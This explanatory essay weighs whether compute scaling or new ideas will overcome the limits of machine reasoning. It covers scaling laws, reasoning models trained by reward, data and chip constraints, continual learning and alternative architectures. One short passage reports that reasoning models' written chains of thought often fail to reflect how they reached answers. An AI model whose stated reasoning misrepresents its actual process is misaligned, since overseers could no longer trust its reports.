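# Will scaling or new ideas overcome the limits of machine reasoning?

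## The question, and how machines are made to reason

Automated reasoning is the use of machines to draw conclusions or solve problems that take several steps. Programs have done it since the 1950s, and in May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Yet machines still fail at reasoning tasks, some of them far easier, and researchers disagree about the remedy. Some expect more computing power, more data and gradual improvements to known methods to fix the failures. Others think fixing them will take a fundamentally new idea. A wider version of the question concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and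 colleagues (2026) call this "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting".

People disagree about what counts as "reasoning." Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes the basic procedure as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from each other, and reports considerable evidence that language models may reach sound conclusions some other way. The definition above depends only on results, so a machine that reliably solves long problems counts as reasoning, whatever happens inside it. The weakness of this definition is that a system can get problems right for bad reasons and then fail as soon as their form changes.

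### Symbolic programs and language models

In the older, symbolic tradition, a programmer writes down facts and rules as symbols, and the program applies the rules, searching for a chain of steps from the premises to the goal. The Logic Theorist, which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell helped to write in the 1950s, worked like this. If the rules are sound, so is every conclusion, and anyone can check the steps.

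But somebody has to write the rules. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the rivals of today's language models, describes how AI researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words.

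The other problem is the search itself. Each yes-or-no variable in a puzzle doubles the number of combinations. If each lesson in a timetable can fall in either the morning or the afternoon, three lessons allow eight timetables and ten allow 1,024. A machine that tests a billion timetables a second would take about 13 days to test them all for 50 lessons, and about 37,000 years for 70. With a million times more computing power, it would take two weeks for 70 lessons, but about 39,000 years for 90. A million is roughly 2 multiplied by itself 20 times, so a millionfold increase in power lets the machine search only about 20 more variables in the same time. Computer scientists call this growth in the number of combinations combinatorial explosion.

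If someone instead found a method whose work doubled only with every *second* lesson, the original machine could handle 100 lessons in 13 days. This example illustrates the case for new ideas. Practical programs use similar tricks to discard whole branches of the search without visiting them. This makes many large problems easy, but on hard ones the work still doubles as lessons are added.

Language models descend from a different line of work. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a small network that learns from experience by adjusting the strengths of its connections, so nobody has to write rules for it. Large current models have hundreds of billions of these adjustable strengths, or parameters, and some have a trillion or more. Nearly all use a design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. The model reads a text and assigns a probability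 to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To produce an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Such a model can go straight to a promising step when there are too many possibilities for a blind search, but nothing guarantees that the step is valid.

Some systems combine the two traditions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, software that checks formal proofs line by line. OpenAI's model did not rely on Lean, at least for the May 2026 problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told Quanta Magazine that the model worked through its own written reasoning, as a person would.

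### How a language model becomes a reasoning model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a very large dataset of text. After every batch, a standard procedure slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that would have made the actual tokens more probable. Developers measure progress by the pretraining loss, the average error of the model's predictions on text they have held back. (More exactly, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, also called log-perplexity.) A lower loss means better predictions. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly. If the text is a mathematics problem, the continuation may be a correct solution or a typical mistake, because pretraining favors output that resembles what people write.

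In 2022 researchers found they could get better answers from such models without further training. If they put examples of worked reasoning before the question, or just asked the model to think step by step, it wrote out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering and got more simple logic and arithmetic problems right. Writing out the steps helps in part because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so a longer text allows more computation, and the model can read back its intermediate results.

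The next stage trains the model to do this habitually. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, developers give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests to pass. The model writes many attempts, each with its own chain of thought. In the simplest scheme, the program gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less so. Over many problems, the model learns to produce the kind of chain that leads to right answers, without needing to be shown a solution.

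OpenAI released the first model of this kind, o1, in 2024. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the first convincing results to an internal project in mid-2023. He also concedes that current training algorithms generally improve what is easy to measure faster than what is hard to measure. The reward is clear for code and formal proofs because a computer can check whether the code runs or the proof is correct, but it has no comparable way to check a legal argument.

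Rewarding a model only for its answer does not train it to write a chain of thought that accurately records how it reached that answer. Quanta Magazine cites a 2025 test of open reasoning models on mathematics questions in which 30 to 60 percent of the written steps had hardly any effect on the answer.

After training, an operator can still increase inference compute, the computing power used to answer questions. The operator can let the model write for longer, or have it answer the same question many times and either keep the most common answer or let a checker choose one. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for inference with every question. On the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, early reasoning models scored between 50 and 80 percent, while other language models usually scored below 30. The reasoning models' answers cost 10 to 74 times as much.

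### What enlarging a model buys

The case for scaling starts from a regularity in the pretraining loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) writes it in its simplest form:

loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

C is the computing power used in training, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. The loss has a floor because human text is not fully predictable, so even a perfect model would make some wrong predictions. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the part above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 percent. The next tenfold increase removes 11 percent of what remains. The loss keeps falling, but each further cut takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the loss above the floor takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute, the same factor needed for 20 lessons in the timetable.

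A good deal hangs on α, and the two best-known estimates differ.

| Increase in training compute | Loss above the floor removed, α = 0.05 | Loss above the floor removed, α = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% | 30% |
| 100 times | 21% | 51% |
| 1,000 times | 29% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 88% |

The smaller value comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). They trained transformers of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell as a smooth power law in model size, data and compute, with some of these trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly affected the loss. They fitted their curves without a floor, so their 11 percent is a share of the whole loss, though they noted that the trend must eventually flatten.

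Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula with a floor and two further terms:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. When compute is split optimally between the two, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the exponent for compute is (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154. This exponent is larger than 0.05, but it applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, which is much smaller than the total. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, only 0.25 above the floor. Ten times the compute would lower the loss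 by about 0.07.

This work became famous for correcting how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They traced part of the discrepancy to the learning rate, which sets the size of the parameter adjustments and which developers lower during training. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule for every run, regardless of length, which made shorter training look less effective than it could be.

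To test the claim, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher.

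Later work has both supported the rule and shown its limits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives why the best ratio of text to parameters stays nearly constant as compute budgets grow. The ratio depends on the difference between the two exponents, which in practice are almost equal. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula gave poor predictions for large training runs when fitted to small ones, and that the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened, which is a reason for caution in extending the curve by several more factors of ten. The simplest form of the law, with compute as its only input, also leaves out the need for new text. In that form, the loss approaches its floor as compute grows, however the compute is used, whereas in the two-term formula the loss of a model that runs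 out of new text gets stuck above the floor.

The loss does not directly measure the abilities people want from a model. A drop from 1.94 to 1.87 does not correspond to any particular proof or plan that the model can now manage. Forecasters therefore also use capability indexes, which combine many benchmarks into a single score; the research group Epoch AI publishes one. No law linking compute to reasoning is as clean as the one for the loss.

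### What counts as a limit

People use the word "limit" for quite different things, and arguments about scaling go wrong when they slide from one to another.

Some problems are beyond any machine. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop on that input. Neither more hardware nor new ideas can change this, so the result does not favour either side of the dispute.

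A machine could solve other problems in principle, like the timetable with 90 lessons, but its method would need more computation than anyone can provide. Unless someone proves that every possible method needs that much, the limit is in the method rather than the problem, and a better method may turn up.

Most of what newspapers report as the limits of AI is what present systems happen to get wrong, rather than either of these. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely on puzzles under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the cause was a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Whoever is right, a failure like that describes the systems of a particular time, and later ones may not share it. The dispute is mainly about failures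 of this sort, and about whether some of them are really problems of cost. If a weakness shrinks by only a tenth with every tenfold increase in compute, more compute will in theory keep reducing it, but no budget will be large enough to get rid of it.

### Breakthrough or refinement: the reasoning models of 2024

Scaling means giving a known method more computing power, more data or a larger model. An incremental method refines a known approach without replacing its basic principle. Chinchilla, for example, kept the transformer, the prediction task and the amount of computing power, but got better results by dividing that computing power better between model size and training data. Such improvements add up to algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A conceptual breakthrough is a new principle that makes possible what scaling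 or refining the earlier approach would not have achieved with feasible resources. The move from hand-written rules to networks that learn from data seems to qualify, because more interviews would not have captured the knowledge that the doctors could not put into words.

The definition of a breakthrough has two parts, a new principle and a claim about what would have happened without it. The second part is hard to test because developers who find a better method stop working on the old one, so they rarely learn how far it would have gone.

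The reasoning models show how much trouble this causes. They can easily be made to look like a refinement, because they are built on an ordinary pretrained transformer, reinforcement learning is decades old, and the chain of thought was already a known prompting trick. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a critic of the grander claims for these models, told Quanta Magazine that "there is no extra magic" in them. Pachocki, whose company built the first one, agrees with him on this but on little else. He sees the new algorithms of recent years largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", and adds that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute.

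Others draw the line between scaling and new ideas differently. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the five-yearly assessment by an expert panel at Stanford, which found that scaling is running short of good data and costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Pachocki would count time to reason as part of scaling, but the panel treats it as something that comes after. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses the term "paradigm shift" when discussing models that act as agents, because learning now also happens while the model is in use.

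GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, suggests that size alone would not have delivered the gains of the reasoning models at a price anyone wanted to pay. It was OpenAI's largest model up to then and did not use a chain of thought. IEEE Spectrum called its performance underwhelming and described how researchers were turning from larger models to longer thinking. But it is only one model, and the scaling law predicts only a modest drop in loss from each tenfold increase, so there was no reason to expect a dramatic improvement from the next size up. Pachocki also writes that better pretraining has since made models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning.

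The reasoning models probably pass the test of cost, though the evidence is thin. Whether they rest on a new principle depends on how one describes the old one. If the old principle was "train a large network with a lot of compute", nothing has changed. If it was "imitate human text", then rewarding a model for being right, whether or not a person ever wrote such a solution, is a new principle. The second description seems better because it states what the training aims at, but choosing between them is a judgement that the data can't settle.

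Both camps that Sarma and colleagues describe can claim reinforcement learning on checkable answers as evidence for their view. Those who think the current approach suffices allow for improved training techniques and chain-of-thought reasoning. Moderates in the other camp expect "new training paradigms" to bridge the gap. The method fits either description, so what reasoning models have achieved since 2024 counts as a success for scaling and gradual improvement if the method is a refinement, but as evidence that scaling had begun to stall and needed a new idea if it is a breakthrough.

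Statements about the future have the same problem. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that there is another architecture to find, one that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on earlier networks. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as a retreat by a former believer in scaling. It may be, but Altman could make that bet while still believing that the transformer is improving, and Pachocki could count the new architecture as one more discovery along the path.

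In 2025, language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If two researchers had bet in 2022 on whether models would win a gold medal without a conceptual breakthrough, they would now agree on every score and training method but still could not say who had won, because it is unclear whether those methods count as a conceptual breakthrough.

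## The arguments for scaling and for new ideas

The case for scaling rests on three premises: the pretraining loss falls predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters; a lower loss brings new reasoning abilities; and developers can keep adding all three. The case for new ideas rests on the premises that people learn from far less data than machines do and keep learning all their lives, that current models have no mechanism for learning this way, and that more of the same training won't give them one. The two sets of premises are partly compatible, since someone could believe that the loss will keep falling for years and still expect the resulting machine to learn poorly despite knowing a great deal.

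### Why better prediction might bring reasoning

Few people dispute that the loss has fallen roughly as predicted. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was more than ten times larger than any earlier network, and many people wrongly expected the benefits of size to have tailed off by then. The essayist Gwern admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* to having been one of them.

The usual objection to scaling is that each gain takes too much compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* restates the older scaling law in terms of accuracy, defined as one divided by the loss. With an exponent of 0.05, accuracy grows as the twentieth root of compute. Sara Hooker, who worked at Google Brain and Cohere before co-founding the start-up Adaption Labs, went further in The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026), saying that scaling laws are "broken now" and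 that making models bigger "is done". Her explanation was milder. She allowed that pretraining may still bring gains, but said nobody is going to make a model four times larger next year, whereas a few years ago developers did that or more annually. That is a claim about what developers will pay for, and it could be true even if the scaling law held perfectly.

Pachocki has a reply to the complaint about price. In a post that OpenAI published in November 2026, he predicts that as the loss nears its floor, smaller drops will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. This conjecture is hard to check because, as he says, nobody knows where the floor is.

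It is harder to say whether a lower loss brings reasoning at all. The argument that it does starts from the fact that a model that predicts text can also be used to compress it. A standard coding scheme can store a token in about −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three. The size of the compressed file is the total number of bits for all the tokens in the text, so training that lowers the loss also makes the file smaller.

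Suppose the text contains the line "4,817 × 36 = 173,412", and treat each digit as a token. A model that has learned only that digits follow an equals sign gives each of the six digits in the answer a probability of about a tenth, for a total loss of about 20 bits, while a model that can multiply has almost no loss. Memorising won't help much, because most long multiplications in new text have not appeared before. The most efficient way to predict the answer is to carry out the process that produced it, and the same should be true of the last line of a proof or the output of a program.

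This shows that reasoning lowers the loss, but a model can also lower it without reasoning, by learning more names, dates and turns of phrase. Sums and proofs are a small part of what people write. As the easy gains run out, more of the remaining loss will plausibly lie in passages that take thought, but nobody has been able to work out from this which ability will appear when.

Pachocki argues from the track record of scaling instead. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 made good use of a chain of thought, and the models of 2026 have what he calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Meanwhile, the loss on OpenAI's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76. He stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects new abilities after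 the next drop in loss but doesn't know what they will be.

Critics can use that admission to support their case. Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, takes from her essay the point that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not downstream performance. The success of small models is stronger evidence against the slogan "bigger is better" than against Pachocki's argument, because a small model trained on more or better text may also have the lower loss.

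A chain of thought raises ability drastically without reducing the loss, which is more awkward for him, and he lists this among the weaknesses of his measure. OpenAI also added large amounts of reinforcement learning during the same years in which the loss fell, so we can't separate the effects of the two from the record alone. He thinks the later training "elicits" abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Testing this would require giving the same reinforcement learning to base models with different losses and comparing the results.

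### Text, chips and power

The remaining premise is that the inputs can keep growing. In the past decade they have grown very fast. Google DeepMind's Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, give these rates:

| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar of hardware | 1.5 times |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3 times (6 in a more recent estimate) |
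| All three together | about 11 times, which they round down to 10 |

The hardware and spending rates together account for the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs. If these trends continue to the end of the decade, developers will have the equivalent of about a thousand times today's computing power. Genewein and colleagues warn that each factor is uncertain and that multiplying them compounds the uncertainty.

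Text is the input most likely to run short. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If text and parameters should grow in equal proportion, a training run of 10^27 operations, about 1,700 times Chinchilla's, needs about 58 trillion tokens. With compute growing fourfold a year, the amount of text needed doubles every year, faster than the amount people write grows. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, sees language models as both a success and a failure by the standard of his Bitter Lesson, the maxim that general methods that exploit computation beat built-in human knowledge. He says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that they could absorb the whole internet, but that the internet is finite.

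Defenders of scaling have several answers to the worry about data. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that there is "some truth" in it but that developers can still get more out of existing text and architectures. Genewein and colleagues think models may get past the shortage relatively smoothly by training on data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world.

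Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, says this is because somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. For example, to teach a drone to fly by echolocation, a company would first need experts who knew how such a drone should fly. Their interviewer objected that self-driving car companies have trained largely in simulation and done well. Javed asked in reply how many engineers had to keep fixing the simulator whenever it didn't match the road.

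That point is fair for driving but weaker for code or formal mathematics, where a program can judge what is good. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology made roughly this distinction some years ago. It noted that programs can learn Go by playing against themselves because the game is a closed world with fixed rules. It expected that code might work similarly but that most open-ended tasks would not. So synthetic data probably does extend scaling, but mostly in the subjects where machine reasoning is already strongest.

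Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of text, because it needs problems instead. But the model learns little from each attempt. An attempt 10,000 tokens long is graded only as right or wrong, which gives at most one bit of information, whereas in pretraining the model learns something from each of the 10,000 tokens. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggests adding a value function, a running estimate of how well an attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong, without waiting for checkmate. But he says a value function would only make the training faster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adds that there is no well-fitted public trend for this kind of training, and accuses its promoters of borrowing the prestige of the pretraining curve.

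A shortage of chips held scaling back for a time. GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and many people concluded that scaling was over. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI explained that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the earlier trend. That would have occupied at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 graphics processors (GPUs), probably for about three months. But OpenAI needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments, and reinforcement learning was then a much more efficient way to improve a model. He also said that making a model a hundred times larger every two years would require a tenfold increase in capacity each year, which he considered unrealistic, but that doing so every three years might be feasible. He expected the first pretraining run of 10^27 operations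 in 2027.

Pachocki has since reported that OpenAI's pretraining progress accelerated steeply during 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. This fits a pause in pretraining progress better than an end to it, though he doesn't say how much of the gain came from size.

Power is harder to judge. An H100, the standard AI chip of 2025, draws up to 700 watts, so 200,000 of them need 140 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the number of chips in the largest training run grew as fast as spending has, by 2.5 times a year, they would need about 14 gigawatts after five years, roughly the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. More efficient chips would reduce that. Projections of this kind have a poor record, because they hold the method fixed. Marcus once cited an estimate that scaling up to master BIG-bench, then a leading collection of tests, would take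 more than a quarter of the electricity that the United States used in 2022. Tests of that generation are no longer difficult for AI models, and no training run has used anywhere near that much electricity.

None of this makes growth impossible for the next few years, though the supply of human text is the tightest limit.

### People learn from less

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel that the field was in an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and is now moving back to research. Companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, since adding compute and data would improve the model. Now that the systems are so large, he doesn't believe another hundredfold increase would transform everything, though he is sure it would make a difference. He thinks the most fundamental problem is that models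 "generalize dramatically worse than people".

People learn from far less data than language models do. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words every day would take in about 164 million by age 15. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, several thousand times as much, and current models use more. Sutskever says a teenager knows less than a model but knows it "much more deeply" and doesn't make the same mistakes. He has watched a model fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

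Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks the models resemble the first student, to an even greater degree, because developers build training exercises that look like the tests they want the models to do well on.

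Sutskever accepts that evolution did the pretraining for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. That may be why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn reading, mathematics and programming efficiently, and these are too recent for evolution to explain, so he concludes that people have a better learning algorithm than models do. He says he could be wrong if human neurons do more computation than scientists think, because compute would then explain part of the difference.

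The argument is fairly strong evidence that a better way of learning exists, but much weaker evidence that machines need one. A model that needs a thousand times as much text as a person can still become the better mathematician, provided the text exists and somebody pays to train on it. The gap matters most where data is scarce, such as in a new field or in a company's internal practices. Sutskever says he has opinions about the missing principle but that commercial circumstances prevent him from discussing them.

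### What happens after training

Unlike people, language models mostly do not keep learning from their work. Sutton says the weights, or parameters, of the models people use "never change." He finds it odd that anyone has to say "continual learning", since the word "learning" already implies that it continues.

But models do adapt while in use. They can learn a new task from examples in their context window, the text available to them when they answer. Larger windows and stored notes extend this ability. It appeared in GPT-3 as a result of scale, without developers designing it, and is probably the best reason to think that other kinds of learning might emerge the same way.

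Hassabis doubts that this is enough. In Y Combinator's *Agents, AGI & The Next Big Scientific Breakthrough*, he describes the current approach as duct tape, because systems put everything into the context window, including unimportant or wrong information, and then have to find the right item. A million tokens holds only about 20 minutes of live video. An assistant that followed someone's life for a month would need a different kind of memory.

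A few companies do update the weights. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and retrains the model on the whole batch. Javed counts this as continual learning, but an inefficient kind, because a user who wants to teach the model one thing has to compete with everyone else's preferences. Training on a batch helps avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting a whole network to fit a single new example damages what it knew before.

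Patel argues that more of today's training won't cure this. AI companies pay a supply chain of firms to build exercises that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He reasons that this spending is a waste if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher who was present said it would be easy to train a model for that. But Patel argues that nobody has to build a training program for a human colleague every time a laboratory prepares its slides differently.

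The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a company might teach a model Excel in advance simply because doing it once is cheaper than doing it separately in every office. Patel concedes this for common tools but answers that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. That seems right, but it means that what the companies spend money on is weak evidence of what they believe.

Another reply is that the rehearsed skills only have to be good enough to produce an automated AI researcher, many copies of which could then work out how machines should learn from experience. Patel finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century. That was easier to argue in 2025, before an OpenAI model began to resolve open mathematical questions one after another, as Pachocki describes. He thinks a similar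 run of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, though he grants that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. If he is right, scaling would produce the new idea, a result both camps could cite in their favor.

The other well-known critics say less about why scaling would fall short, at least in their short statements. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said before leaving the company in 2025 that human-level AI won't come "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Marcus writes that he has always held that scaling would not lead to AGI, "and it hasn't". It hasn't so far, but defenders of scaling never promised AGI by 2026 at whatever scale companies had reached. Marcus also lists Hassabis among those who have given up on scaling, which overstates Hassabis's position.

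Nearly everyone quoted here has a financial stake in the outcome. OpenAI needs investors to keep paying for data centers, while Sutskever, LeCun, Hooker and Sutton all lead or have founded companies that will be worth more if the large laboratories are on the wrong track. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* argued, after earlier reversals of this kind, that trusting industry leaders' forecasts is folly. The arguments of the people quoted here can still be good, but their agreement with each other is weak evidence that they are right.

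### How the alternatives would work

LeCun proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A model that predicts a street video pixel by pixel uses much of its capacity on details such as the flutter of leaves, which are unpredictable and unimportant. JEPA predicts a summary instead. One network, an encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, and a second encoder does the same for a part hidden from the first. A predictor then estimates the second list from the first, and training reduces the difference between the estimate and the real list. This allows the encoders to leave out unpredictable details. They could also produce the same list for every video, which would make the predictions perfect but useless, so designers take precautions, such as making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first.

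To act, the system also feeds possible actions into the predictor and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. A predictor that models how actions change the world is called a world model. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move unfamiliar objects on command, Transformer reports. This is evidence of learning from little data, but this kind of planning still works only for fairly short and specific tasks. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, wants to extend it to abstract cause and effect, such as the consequences of a business decision, but that remains theoretical. V-JEPA 2 also uses transformer networks, so the new idea is what the system predicts rather than the kind of network.

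Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules or search, and they have the longest list of successes. In AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go, a network suggested promising moves and judged positions, while a search program followed the moves through the exact rules of the game. The network narrowed a search that would otherwise have been too large, and the search corrected errors in the network's initial evaluations. Hassabis also counts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as neurosymbolic. AlphaEvolve pairs language models with an evolutionary method. The models propose changes to a program, a scorer tests them, and the best versions are the starting point for the next round. Genewein and colleagues credit it with faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and with improvements to circuits that are now in production.

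The weakness is that somebody must supply the rules or the scorer. Sutton notes that in Go and in mathematics the machine is told exactly what each move does. He also claims that no system has yet learned a model of its world and then planned with it, but DeepMind's MuZero did both for board games and Atari video games. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system has done both with abstractions it discovered for itself.

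Oak Lab's plan has two parts. First, Sutton wants to give each weight in the network its own learning rate, or step size, instead of the usual single rate for all weights. The system would learn these step sizes as it goes. Most would become tiny, so a new example would change a few weights and leave the rest of the network's knowledge intact. The second part is continual backprop, which Sutton and colleagues have published in *Nature*. It addresses a network's gradual loss of the ability to learn. A new network starts with random weights, and training reduces that variety. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then determines which are useful.

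Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" this way. Javed adds that developers couldn't add the method to an existing model but would have to train a new one from scratch, because the network has to learn how to learn along with everything else. Oak Lab hopes to put the parts together in the next couple of years, but until it does so in a large model, the cure remains a promising hypothesis. Hooker's company is pursuing a similar goal with cheaper methods, such as changing how a model chooses its words without retraining it. Unlike Sutton, she expects today's reinforcement learning and longer thinking to remain useful.

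These proposals have each shown strengths in a narrow domain, but none has yet matched the breadth of the language models they are supposed to replace.

### Hassabis's even odds

Hassabis takes a position between the camps. In the Y Combinator talk of April 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, he was sure that large-scale pretraining, reinforcement learning and chains of thought will be part of the final design for AGI. He said that continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency are still missing. He put the odds at "about 50-50" between existing techniques scaling up to these with "some incremental innovation" and one or two big ideas still being needed. He didn't think there were more than two left to find.

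Hassabis's first possibility combines scaling with incremental improvements to known methods, and only his second requires a conceptual breakthrough. People often shorten his estimate to an even chance that scaling is enough, which leaves out those improvements. He gave the same odds earlier that month in 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026). According to the transcript on Versolexis, he added that the returns to scaling are lower than at the start but "still very substantial", and that he disagrees with LeCun. For Hassabis, the open question is whether a large language model will be the whole of an AGI system or only its main component.

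In January, when Kantrowitz pressed him, he had said he would probably side with those who think one or two big innovations are needed. The shift from "probably" to even odds three months later is small and may only reflect how the interviewers phrased the question.

Hassabis's example of what present systems cannot do is invent Go. AlphaGo played a famous move that no expert expected, but he wants a system that, when asked for a game with simple rules that would take lifetimes to master, could invent one as good as Go. He thinks something is missing, but allows that nothing may be, and that a sufficiently creative person could already get such a result from today's tools. He is therefore unsure about what current models can do as well as what future ones will need.

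By October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year, as he said in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) links the change partly to progress with autonomous agents. In April he had expected AGI around 2030 while giving even odds that a big idea was missing, so he must have expected any missing idea to turn up within a few years. The shorter forecast could mean that he has more faith in existing methods or that he thinks the breakthroughs are closer, so it doesn't show that he now favors scaling.

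## What overcame earlier limits on machine reasoning

AI researchers have met apparent limits before and overcome many of them. For each one, we can ask what people thought machines could not do, and whether computing power, data, refinement or a new idea changed that.

### Lighthill's diagnosis

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, to review the field and help it decide what to fund. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His *Lighthill Report* (1973) found that little had come of the hopes of the previous 25 years, and singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. He wrote that in theorem proving it had quickly cancelled out the advantages of faster computers. He also wrote that recognising handwriting looked "completely out of reach", that the money spent on recognising ordinary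 speech had been "wholly wasted", and that the best chess programs played like county club amateurs.

In his view, stored human knowledge did work. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. It did fairly well because its developers had put in very detailed information about that subject, whereas general-purpose programs had always disappointed.

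John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" was a device for reducing it. But in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he too thought master-level chess would take more than better search. He expected that programs would have to recognise patterns of play, as strong players do. Both he and the critic he was answering turned out to be wrong, because faster search was enough.

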